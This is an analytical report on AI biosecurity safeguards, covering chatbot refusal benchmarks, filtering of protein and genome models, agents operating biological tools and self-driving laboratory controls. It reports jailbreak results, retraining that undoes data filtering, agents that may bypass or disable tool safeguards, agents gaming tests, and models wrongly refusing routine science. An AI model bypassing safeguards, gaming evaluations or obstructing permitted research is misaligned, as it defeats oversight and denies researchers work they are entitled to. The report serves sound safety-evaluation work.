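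| Grok 4.7 | early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7 | early November 2026 | about 80% | 97–99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | summer 2026 | 66% | 99% |
| GLM-5.2 | by July 2026 | 33.4% | 98–100% |

Marshall and colleagues had called wrongful refusal a problem for only a few models, and the worst they tested still answered 76.3% of the harmless questions. By late October, Opus 5.5 was answering less than half that share. Within a week, the share it answered rose by 19 percentage points, and it still refused almost every risky request. Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier gone from refusing 45.5% of risky requests to refusing 73.5%, while the share of harmless ones it answered barely changed. In both cases SecureBio found that the filters around the model had changed, which suggests that better filters can reduce either wrongful refusals or answers to risky requests without increasing the other.

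More than 40% of the risky prompts that the four most cautious models answered were on a single topic, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. A group that tests many companies' models can spot a shared weakness like this more easily than any one company can.

One company's refusals also do little to stop a person who can go elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts at least some of the time. It is an older model, so some of its answers may have been useless. GLM-5.2 is more worrying, because it refused only a third of the risky prompts and also scored highest in Reflection AI's virology comparison. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* acknowledges that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely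 available. A company that pays for a good filter still protects its own reputation, but its spending does less to protect the public.

### What a wrongful refusal costs

Dangerous requests are presumably rare, so most of the people stopped by even a fairly accurate filter will be honest. If one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous, a filter that catches 99% of dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones will block about 500 harmless questions for every dangerous one.

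LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who described his daily experience with leading models in May 2026 as "one of frustration". LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested whether AI agents spot hazards hidden in research tasks without refusing ordinary tasks. Its *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* summarizes the result, which was that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine science more often than tasks with a hidden danger. If that holds up elsewhere, safeguards are obstructing researchers while often missing disguised threats. LatchBio has an interest in this result because its customers are the people these refusals annoy.

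Some refusals are deliberate. Even after the August update, Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The company gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter can't easily distinguish medical from harmful uses based only on a request about venom toxins.

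Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from the same month, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but at the time it limited biology and chemistry researchers to the company's less capable Opus models. Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its stronger models. The November release widened access, but scientists still have to apply, and an established laboratory can pass such checks more easily than a newcomer without an institution.

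Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make its filters more accurate, since a biologist who is wrongly blocked might take their business to a competitor. But this incentive is stronger for reducing wrongful refusals than for stopping dangerous answers, because customers complain about refusals straight away, while a dangerous answer may never be discovered. Unless outsiders test for both errors, a company under pressure from its users could loosen a filter and describe the change as an improvement in accuracy.

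### What corporate researchers publish

Looking only at biological weapons could make company spending seem more generous than it is. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined which safety subjects companies publish on. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by subject. They divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors.

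Companies concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that appear once people use a model. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found 67 such papers from companies (4% of the companies' output) and 217 from universities (6% of theirs).

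| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Effects on users' behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 |

The universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so in proportion to their output, companies wrote about accuracy, meaning false or invented answers, roughly twice as often. This fits the idea that firms work on failures their customers notice. Companies look much weaker on medicine, where a mistake can hurt a patient who did not choose the software.

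The study has no category for laboratories or industrial plants, so it can't show directly that companies neglect them. Its medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would probably miss a paper on whether a chatbot gives sound advice about cell cultures.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of spending, because a short note counts as much as a year-long experiment and unpublished work doesn't count at all. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, where companies report many of their biology tests. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering, even though companies rely heavily on filters. Their data also end more than a year before Anthropic built the Fable safeguards. The low counts are better evidence that companies share little of this work than that they do little of it. That still matters to universities and small developers, which can't reuse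 methods that companies don't share.

### Where the effort stops

AI companies control what outside testers can see. In its essay on the "Bio Mythos" moment, SecureBio says that access varies between developers, and that companies often decide what the testing will cover and don't have to act on the findings. SecureBio would gain from rules requiring more testing, but it also depends on the companies it is criticising, so it has reason not to criticise them lightly.

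SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why access matters. OpenAI switched off its filters, provided a version of the model without trained refusals, and left SecureBio in charge of the methods. That version usually found a known way to get a dangerous sequence past one commercial DNA-screening program, although SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version OpenAI planned to release refused the task, so a tester with only that version would not have learned what the model could do if someone got around the refusal.

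These tests cover chemistry less than biology. Anthropic and OpenAI assess chemical and biological dangers together, but BioTIER is a biology test that covers toxins, and SecureBio says it hopes to add chemical weapons as a subject.

Companies also put much less visible effort into preventing accidents than into preventing deliberate misuse. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the British research centre GovAI, notes that assessments of AI and dangerous biology have largely focused on misuse. It predicts that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories who mean no harm but lack safety training, and it calls for more work on preventing their mistakes.

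Spending on accuracy is easier for a company to justify, because a model that is better at science is easier to sell. OpenAI, for instance, has built GeneBench-Pro, a test of biological reasoning (*Five Things*, 2026). Such a test can help OpenAI compare its models, but a laboratory may not be able to tell from it how often they will be wrong about the laboratory's own experiments.

The amounts spent on this work are hard to estimate. Mueller and Donoughe name SecureBio's funders but don't say how much they gave. Reflection AI reports that safety examples made up 1.6% of the data in one stage of training its safety model, but that share can't be converted into a budget. Anthropic's $50,000 in credits pays for research with its models, but a scientist could spend all of it without checking any answers for accuracy.

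The tests also reflect the emphasis on misuse. BioTIER gives a model credit for answering a harmless question whether or not the answer is correct. If a hobbyist asks how to grow a harmless microbe, a model can pass with instructions that would ruin the culture or that leave out a basic safety precaution.

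## What is missing for models trained on biological data?

Protein and genome models take sequences as input instead of requests in words, so they need different safeguards from chatbots. Most have none, and many probably don't need any, but researchers have only begun to measure which ones do.

### What goes in and what comes out

Protein sequences use an alphabet of 20 letters, one for each common amino acid. ESM-2, a family of protein models that many other developers build on, learned by predicting hidden letters in millions of proteins from the rest of each sequence. Evolution tends to keep the letters a protein needs, so a model that has learned which letters usually appear where can help predict which changes will do damage.

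To score a mutation, a biologist compares the probability that the model gives to the new letter with the probability it gives to the original one:

log p(new) − log p(original)

If the original letter gets 30% and the new one 3%, the score is about −2.3, which suggests the mutation harms the protein. Researchers compare such scores with laboratory measurements of how well many mutants worked. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutants in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than chance.

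Genome models work on DNA, which has four letters. Evo 2 predicts each letter from the ones before it, so it can also write DNA one letter at a time. Aharony cites an experiment in which researchers used it to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made 285 of the designs, and 16 worked. Other biological models return a shape, a category or a single number, such as how tightly a drug should bind to its target.

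A vaccine designer and an attacker could enter the same viral protein and ask for the same scores, so these inputs and outputs reveal little about a user's intent. Biological models also need a different baseline from chatbots. Chatbot tests such as the VCT compare a model with human experts because the main fear is that a chatbot will give a novice an expert's skill. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some biological tools could instead advance the scientific frontier. An evaluator testing for that has to know what the best laboratories could already do without the tool.

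Many tests start by measuring how well a model predicts known sequences. A common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ))

where N is the number of letters and p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the correct letter at position i. This is roughly the number of letters the model is still choosing between. On DNA, pure guessing scores 4 and perfect prediction scores 1.

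Low perplexity on a group of viruses means that a model has learned their patterns, but it may still be unable to write a working virus. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 genome models on 58,314 viral sequences. Among the models that can write DNA, those that predicted viral sequences well did not always write sequences with the structure that a working gene needs.

### How many models have safeguards

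In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of the over 360 models in Epoch AI's biology database had any safeguard. They counted filtering the training data, evaluating risks, refusing some requests and controlling access as safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the figure as 3% of 375. Both figures amount to about ten models. The sample was not random, because Villalobos and Atanasov favoured recent models that were especially capable, large or influential. The most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

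In Epoch AI's count of 1,196 models, published in April 2026, 3.2% had safeguards, almost the same share as in the old list. The new count covers only models released since September 2024, so it is not simply a longer version of that list. Epoch AI searched academic databases and found about 34,000 candidate papers. Language models discarded the irrelevant papers and extracted details from the rest, and staff then checked every safeguard the language models had reported. That check would catch false reports of safeguards, but not safeguards they had missed.

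A measure counted as a safeguard only if the developers had carried it out, so a statement that the benefits outweighed the risks did not qualify. Epoch AI reported testing separately this time and found that only 2.3% of models had been evaluated for dangerous abilities before release.

The 3.2% figure overstates how well biology is protected, because the database includes leading chatbots, 95% of which have safeguards. Only 1.4% of the other models have them, or about 17 models. Judging by Epoch AI's percentages, developers excluded dangerous sequences from the training data of about six of these models and applied safety techniques after training to about eleven. Some of the eleven may work much like chatbots, since the database also includes research agents built on general-purpose models.

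Epoch AI's count can't show how many dangerous models are unprotected, or how many of the protected ones are safe. It includes many models that design drug molecules or predict how genes behave, and some of them may need no protection against misuse. Epoch AI also didn't assess whether any of the safeguards work.

### Which models need them most

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools aims to identify which models are worrying. Toby Webster and colleagues published it in September 2025 for RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

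*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) covers eight categories of tools, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. The research team found 1,131 tools through literature searches and expert suggestions, and judged that 367 of them might be at the frontier. From these it chose 57 that covered a wide range of tasks, designs and abilities open to misuse. The team assessed what each of the 57 could contribute to misuse, and how mature and available it was, then combined the results into one score. The score includes maturity and availability because a finished tool that anyone can download is a more urgent problem than an unreleased prototype.

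Thirteen of the 57 tools were rated "red", a high priority for reducing risk. Another 15 were "amber", meaning they need case-by-case review, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, and that the Index found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get. So developers don't seem to have been holding back the riskier tools.

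The 57 tools were deliberately selected from the frontier, so the 23% rated red doesn't apply to biological tools as a whole. The Index also doesn't name the tools, presumably to avoid giving attackers a list to choose from. As a result, outsiders can't check the scores, and a funder can't tell from the published version which 13 developers to help. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a short hackathon project, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out which American and British rules cover these tools, but had to use protein models from Epoch AI's data as a stand-in.

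RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* acknowledges that existing assessments are mostly static. RAND is building an observatory to assess new tools as they appear, along with a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their own models and find suitable safeguards. A university group with no safety budget could use the calculator, although RAND says it won't serve as a safety certificate.

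### What nobody has measured well

Sorting tools by their published descriptions is quicker than testing them, but it relies on those descriptions reflecting what the tools can do. In an August 2026 post on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, Aharony argues that we know surprisingly little about this. Aharony calls for direct tests of what biological models can do, and asks how far their abilities carry over to organisms left out of training, what makes the models improve, and which safeguards make sense when most models are open.

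Some direct tests now exist. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model predicts viral sequences, ranks mutations and estimates a strain's virulence. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) points out that no benchmark yet converts scores like these into a level of danger. If a model's rank correlation on viral mutations rises from 0.2 to 0.4, nobody can say how much more likely a harmful design is to work, if at all.

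Finding out would mean comparing predictions with laboratory results, preferably on harmless stand-ins. Aharony thinks few people have the skills to do this, and that most of those who do are still in training or earning large salaries in industry. Funding is also a problem. In Epoch AI's count, 58 models are built on ESM-2, so a thorough evaluation of it could help dozens of developers, but each of them has a good reason to wait for someone else to pay for it.

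Better tests would also help to prevent wrong results. Ye and colleagues found that genome models were much worse at classifying viruses that belonged to groups missing from the training data or were discovered after the viruses in it. Many earlier studies had split their data at random, which can put near-copies of the same virus in both the training and test sets and make a model look better than it is. A health agency that used such a model to identify a new virus would be using it on the kind of virus it classifies least accurately.

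Which data to restrict depends partly on how far a model's abilities carry over from one organism to another. If a model can handle human viruses only after training on them, restricting that small amount of data could reduce the risk while leaving most biological data unrestricted. If it can learn the same things from data on distant organisms, the restriction would achieve little.

The evidence so far mostly supports the more hopeful possibility. When Wei and colleagues trained Evo 2 further, its new ability transferred readily between closely related viruses but much less between distant ones. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some viral families from a protein model's training data mostly affected its performance on those families. A list that excludes individual species would therefore be weak, while one that excludes whole families might work better. But both studies rely heavily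 on how well models predict sequences, and neither shows that the ability to design a working virus would follow the same pattern.

Larger models do better when everything else is the same, but that is rarely the case across a thousand different models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of one design on the same data, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The largest was clearly better, with a rank correlation on viral mutations 0.196 higher than the smallest model's. Ye and colleagues found that diverse training data mattered more than size, and a small model that they trained on more varied data did 67.5% better than its original version.

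Governments have used size to decide which models need attention. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of computing power for biological models than for others, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes. Even a lower threshold could miss a small model trained on unusually good data.

### Leaving dangerous data out

Evo 2 is the best-known attempt to build a safeguard into an open biological model. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data. When prompted for human virus sequences, the model produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. It was also hardly better than chance at assessing mutations in human viruses, with a rank correlation of 0.034 in tests by Wei and colleagues.

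A low score doesn't prove that excluding those viruses caused Evo 2's weakness, because nobody has an otherwise identical model that trained on them. Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, avoided this problem by training matched protein models with and without viral data. They compared how much each kind improved between the smallest and largest size.

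| Gain in rank correlation, smallest to largest model | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Trained without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filtered models got only about a third of the improvement on viral proteins but almost all of it on everything else. This safeguard therefore has little downside for a developer whose users don't study viruses, but it removes much of what makes the model useful to a vaccine researcher. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some others.

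The bigger weakness is that further training restored much or all of the missing ability in both studies. Maiwald and colleagues found that this took more effort with larger models, but not enough to make filtering a robust safeguard by itself. However, Wei and colleagues' retrained Evo 2 reached a correlation of only 0.164, so the ability it gained was weak. Maiwald and colleagues also say that ESM-2 models are relatively poor on viral proteins, and a better model might lose more from filtering and regain more from retraining.

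Developers have other options, but each has drawbacks. They can offer managed access, which means giving up open weights. Maiwald and colleagues also describe a newer technique that confines risky knowledge to a small part of a model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users.

Another approach is to control the data that someone would need to undo the filter. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of restriction for new pathogen data. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of biological data, has no restrictions. Researchers who need the most sensitive data would run their code inside a secure computing facility, so the data would never leave it. The plan would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak,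 because sharing the data quickly could save lives.

The finding that models need data from a particular viral family supports this plan, but much of that data is already public, and rules for new data can't undo its release. Bloomfield and colleagues are also unsure which data matter most. They give the strictest protection to experiments showing what a virus's mutations do, yet some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough in general, they would have to revise the protection levels.

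Research on these safeguards is also hard to share safely. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their trained models, the data they had removed and their retraining code because these could help someone undo a filter.

### When an agent runs the model

Many biological models are awkward to use. The user has to know which one suits the task, prepare the input, run the software from a command line and interpret the numbers it returns. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 describes how a general-purpose agent could help with all of this. The agent could also link several tools, or recreate part of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software. The Forum worries that more people will be able to use biological models, and that experts will be able to do more with them.

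Current tests can miss the risks that arise when an AI agent operates a biological tool. BioTIER tests a chatbot's answers, while the Global Risk Index rates biological tools one at a time. A tool that seems fairly safe because few people can operate it could become a bigger concern once an agent can operate it for anyone. The Forum therefore wants agents and tools to be evaluated together, including whether an agent can alter or rebuild a tool whose developer had filtered its data or restricted access to it.

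The brief cites two RAND studies from the summer of 2026. In one, agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. The other suggests that safeguards built into a tool won't be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum calls its own conclusions preliminary and bases them partly on conversations with experts.

Agents also make data exclusion less reliable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that a good coding agent could do the retraining itself, so its user wouldn't need to know how. It recommends that developers of powerful biological models check who their users are, and that companies that make agents test privately whether their agents can modify biological models or build new ones.

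It isn't clear who should pay for these tests, since a company that ran them would also be helping rival AI companies and the university groups that make the tools. The Forum writes that some AI developers "may be well-positioned" to evaluate the combined risk, but this doesn't commit any of them to doing it. It also says that they aren't in a position to monitor the wider range of biological tools. If both the agent and the biological model have open weights, there may be nobody monitoring their use.

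### Reasons the gap may matter less

Aharony takes seriously the possibility that general-purpose models could make specialised ones irrelevant. If general-purpose models learn to reason about raw genomes as they do about text, separate safety work on biological models might add little. Dangerous abilities would then mostly be found in models run by companies that already have filters, logs and safety budgets, at least until open-weight models caught up.

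It is still uncertain whether that will happen. Biological data differ from text, and Epoch AI thinks progress in biology depends more on good data than on computing power, so the companies' computing power may not decide the outcome. A general-purpose agent that can run specialised models also has less need to replace them. Some of the missing tests would be useful in either case. For example, a method for checking whether a predicted mutation behaves as expected in the laboratory works just as well if the prediction came from a chatbot.

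The other doubt is whether design is what stops people from making biological weapons. Someone still has to make the harmful sequence, which takes equipment, practice and skills that are hard to learn from a manual. In the experiment with bacterial viruses, only 16 of the 285 designs worked, and the researchers needed a laboratory to find them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* calls for research on the whole path from design to harm, not on design alone. If laboratory work is the main obstacle, money for safety might do more good in laboratories or at the companies that make DNA.

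This argument is much stronger for beginners than for experts. A government weapons programme may already have the laboratory and the staff, and a better design could be what it lacks. AI may also make the laboratory work easier, in which case design tools would matter more.

Aharony acknowledges not knowing how much work is needed. One experiment might show that the apparent gap isn't real, a few researchers might fill it in a year, or filling it might take a new field. A funder could start with the experiment, which would cost far less than a new field and might show whether to pay for one.

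## What is missing for AI that plans or runs laboratory work?

A biological or chemical design has no effect until someone makes it, and AI now helps with the making too. It may write the protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment), advise the person at the bench, or control the robots. Most existing tests examine what the AI writes and give much weaker evidence about what happens when a person or machine acts on it.

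### Written tests of laboratory safety

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) resembles the safety exam a new student might take before starting laboratory work. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 scenarios, covering spotting hazards, judging risks and predicting consequences. None of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards. The human baseline was 65.5%, so a model could beat a typical person and still make many mistakes. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and IBM built the test, with funding from their joint laboratory and the US National Science Foundation.

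Most of those models date from late 2024, and no later run seems to be public, so the 70% figure shouldn't be taken as a limit on current AI. The best recent evidence comes from a different and probably harder test. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 756 questions based on real laboratory records in organic chemistry and materials science. A question might include a photograph of a flask or an instrument reading, along with what the chemist had done so far. The model had to explain what was happening or choose what to do next.

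Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 45.8%. On 100 of the chemistry questions, it scored 43.7%, compared with 45.9% for participants who had or were studying for PhDs and 31.0% for undergraduates. Each group had only five people, so the gap between the model and the PhD group could easily be due to chance. Anthropic has since released stronger models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers, including their own, which looks like a conflict of interest, but they weren't told whose answers they were grading. Human experts who regraded a sample of Opus 4.7's answers gave nearly the same average scores.

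The three best models often misread the evidence, or read it correctly but recommended something that didn't fit it. Models did worst on the stage after a reaction, when a chemist separates and purifies the product and has to remember what went into the flask. Shanghai AI Laboratory led the work with several universities and XtalPi, a drug-discovery company.

*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI models refuse harmful requests, though its name suggests another accident test. It has 3,000 requests, 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. Jiang and colleagues started from substances and conditions that regulators list as hazardous, then swapped some familiar names for formulas or technical terms that a specialist would recognise. An AI model rewrote the requests to make them more varied. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, both from early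 2025, gave harmful answers to 84.9% and 50.3% of the requests respectively.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and its partners, combines part of that test with its own questions and adds geography, including requests to locate sensitive sites. When asked directly, 13 models gave harmful answers 23% to 29% of the time. That is far below the 2025 figures, but the questions are different, so it doesn't prove that models have improved. Some subjects also have few questions (about 49 on medicine and 34 on geography, judging by the steps between scores), so a gap of a few points between two models on those subjects means little.

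Tong and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals. In a separate part of the benchmark, they gave models 3,403 scenarios in which someone tells a robot to do something dangerous, such as mix hazardous chemicals or disable a safety system. The table shows four models that took all three tests.

| Model | Harmful science answers, asked directly | Harmful science answers, with jailbreaks | Dangerous robot instructions followed |
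|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.8% | 1.6% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.9% | 21.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3% | 51.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.6% | 52.6% | 57.0% |

Harmful answers became less common under the jailbreak for nine of the 13 models, although a jailbreak is meant to make them more common. Perhaps models are more likely to refuse an obvious trick than a plain scientific question. Or the judge, another AI model, may have counted some legitimate science as harmful. Either way, the scores from direct questions need checking before anyone relies on them.

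The last column is more useful for laboratories. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the hardest of the 13 models to trick into a harmful science answer, yet it followed more of the dangerous robot instructions than any other model tested. A laboratory that chose its AI by refusal scores could therefore choose one that controls equipment unsafely.

### What changes when the machines are running

An AI running a self-driving laboratory has to notice problems that nobody points out, such as a stuck sensor or a mislabelled bottle, whereas a good exam question contains everything needed to answer it. The same command can also be harmless in one laboratory and dangerous in another. Heating, for example, may be safe for a few drops in a well-cooled vessel but not for a litre in a vessel that cools slowly.

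Small error rates also add up. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 39% chance of making at least one mistake in 500 steps, if its errors are independent. Most mistakes would only spoil a sample, but a test score on separate questions can't show how many would be dangerous or whether the equipment would catch them.

Some experiments are too fast for a person to step in. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for self-driving laboratories, gives the example of a technique that heats a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. It also lists the kinds of accident these laboratories have reported, including overheated reactions, robot collisions and mixed-up materials. It doesn't give the number of accidents or the hours of operation, so nobody can work out an accident rate from the list.

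### How Safe-SDL would work

The design assumes that the AI will sometimes ask for something dangerous, so separate software must approve each action before the equipment moves, however confident the AI is.

Engineers first write down the conditions in which the laboratory may operate. Each condition becomes a function c(x) of the laboratory's state x, which includes its temperatures, pressures, stocks of chemicals and robot positions. The laboratory is within its limits when

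c(x) ≤ 0

for every condition. If a vessel must stay below 80°C, for example, c(x) is the temperature minus 80. Other conditions can keep incompatible chemicals apart or stop a robot arm from entering a space where someone is working.

The AI can't simply change the equipment's settings. Each request goes through six steps:

1. The AI submits the change it wants, and the system records the request and the reasoning behind it.
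2. The system locks the equipment so that no other process can use it, and takes readings from the sensors.
3. A "digital twin", a simulation that the system keeps up to date with sensor data, runs the whole change.
4. Software checks the simulated result against the limits, including what happens along the way.
5. The machines carry out the change, and the system aborts if the readings stray too far from the prediction.
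6. The sensors confirm the result, and the system releases the equipment.

*Safe-SDL* illustrates this with an AI that proposes adding all of a catalyst at once to speed up a reaction. The digital twin predicts a temperature spike of 300°C, so the system rejects the request with an instruction to add the catalyst more slowly. The AI then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the system accepts this.

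A last layer works during the experiment itself. Suppose h is the gap between the current temperature and the 80°C limit. A control barrier function requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a number the engineers choose. The gap may shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the vessel may warm by 2°C a minute at 60°C but by only 0.2°C a minute at 78°C. If the AI asks for more heat than that, the controller uses the closest setting that the rule allows. A safe request goes through unchanged.

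The mathematics guarantees that the temperature stays below the limit only if the engineers have modelled the reaction correctly and the controls are strong enough. If a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, no valve setting will help. The digital twin has the same weakness and will be least reliable for new reactions, which are often the reason for building a self-driving laboratory.

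### The evidence for the design

Control barrier functions are an established idea in control engineering, and some laboratory systems already use parts of the design. Osprey, for instance, requires a person to approve a plan before it reaches the hardware. But *Safe-SDL* reports no experiment of its own. It uses LabSafety Bench and SoSBench to argue that models can't be trusted with safety, and accounts of other systems to argue that the safeguards are practical. The benchmark results show that a laboratory needs some protection, but not that this design would provide it.

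The catalyst story is weak evidence for a similar reason. A convincing test would run the same set of faulty commands with and without the safeguards and count the accidents prevented and the safe experiments blocked. The researchers propose measuring both and say later versions will include results from real use.

They also suggest giving a laboratory more independence after it has run without incident, typically for hundreds of operations. That is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If each operation had a 1% chance of a dangerous failure, a laboratory would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 operations without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 operations without such a failure. A single university laboratory is unlikely to run that many, so laboratories would have to pool their records or rely on other evidence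 of safety.

Researchers at Chinese universities, institutes and a company wrote *Safe-SDL* without a specific grant. Implementing it would cost much more than writing it, because each laboratory needs its own limits and digital twin. A laboratory's owner has good reason to pay for some of this, since an overheated reaction can destroy expensive equipment. But a test set of faulty commands would help every owner, so each could reasonably wait for another to build it.

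### From test scores to results at the bench

The second gap is that nobody knows how well a model's test score predicts what its users can do in a laboratory. Models do well on SecureBio's troubleshooting tests, but a person also has to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and have steady hands.

The trial of 153 beginners mentioned earlier tested this directly. The research organisation Active Site ran it with partners, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to do tasks such as growing cells with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI chatbots.

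About 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference well within chance. Across the individual tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI had their largest advantage over the other group in growing cells, and they tended to get further through the tasks even when they didn't finish.

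This trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but so few people finished in either group that it is weak evidence that the chatbots gave no help. It also left out people with biology degrees, who might benefit most because they are better able to spot a chatbot's mistakes and carry out its good advice. There seems to be no published trial of how much AI helps experienced people with laboratory work.

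A new study will partly fill this gap. The Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy, is paying $3.4m for it, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia plan to recruit about 150 senior undergraduates and first-year graduate students in subjects such as biology. They will randomly assign the students to write or troubleshoot protocols with either a leading AI model or a web search.

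The company Signature Science will then score each protocol and try to carry it out in a laboratory, without knowing how the student produced it. It will use only harmless organisms and standard cell lines. The researchers can then compare a model's benchmark scores, the experts' opinion of the protocols, and whether the protocols work. If the protocols that look best on paper often fail, the written tests that companies and governments rely on may be a poor guide to what works in the laboratory.

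Beginners did the laboratory work themselves in the earlier trial, but professionals will do it in the Virginia study. A student there could get a good result by writing an excellent protocol, even without knowing how to pipette. The new study therefore tests whether AI improves instructions, and will show less about whether it improves people's ability to carry them out.

The Virginia team will also test whether it can remove risky knowledge from a model without making the model less useful. The grant, which also covers this work, comes to nearly $23,000 per student. A written test can cost very little to rerun on a new model, but a trial like this needs new participants and more laboratory time. By the time the results come out, companies will probably have replaced the model used in the trial. The trial is therefore unattractive for any one company to fund, even though every company that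 publishes a biology score would learn how informative that score is.

An equivalent study for machines would give several AI systems the same written tests, then have each run the same harmless experiments on the same robots. If the systems that did well on the written tests also did well in the laboratory, the cheaper written tests could replace the expensive laboratory ones. DARPA's AI Forge programme includes this general problem among its research challenges. Its report warns that current benchmarks don't credibly predict how agents perform in real use, and that a capable agent may learn to recognise a test and game it.

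### Checking whether the science is right

An experiment can go smoothly and still give a false result. *Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an AI-directed synthesis made the intended chemical and an unexpected by-product with the same mass. The instrument identified molecules by mass, so it couldn't tell the two apart. The system continued as if the step had worked and ended up with a complex mixture. No safety limit would have stopped it, because nothing dangerous happened. The solution was to add a second kind of measurement.

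Checks like that become more important when AI produces many more ideas to test. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 drug candidates, ten of which work. A quick test that detects 90% of the good ones and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones will pass about nine good candidates and 50 bad ones, so only 15% of those that pass will work. Repeating the test on those that passed would raise this to about 77% if the errors were independent, but would help very little if the same faulty instrument caused the errors both times.

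AI Forge's challenge on scientific discovery deals with cases where, unlike in this example, the examiners may not know what a right answer looks like. The challenge is about research done on computers, so it covers hypotheses, analyses and experimental plans more than the work of laboratory robots. The AI Forge report separates outputs that someone can check, such as code, proofs and experimental results, from explanations and research judgements, where experts may disagree.

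The programme calls for better ways to combine expert opinions, as well as AI judges and methods for testing them. Each result should come with a record of its evidence and any errors found, so that other scientists can decide whether to build on it. One practical way to test a judge would be to give it old research proposals whose outcomes are known and were not in its training data. But a judge that does well on these proposals may still misjudge a discovery unlike any of them.

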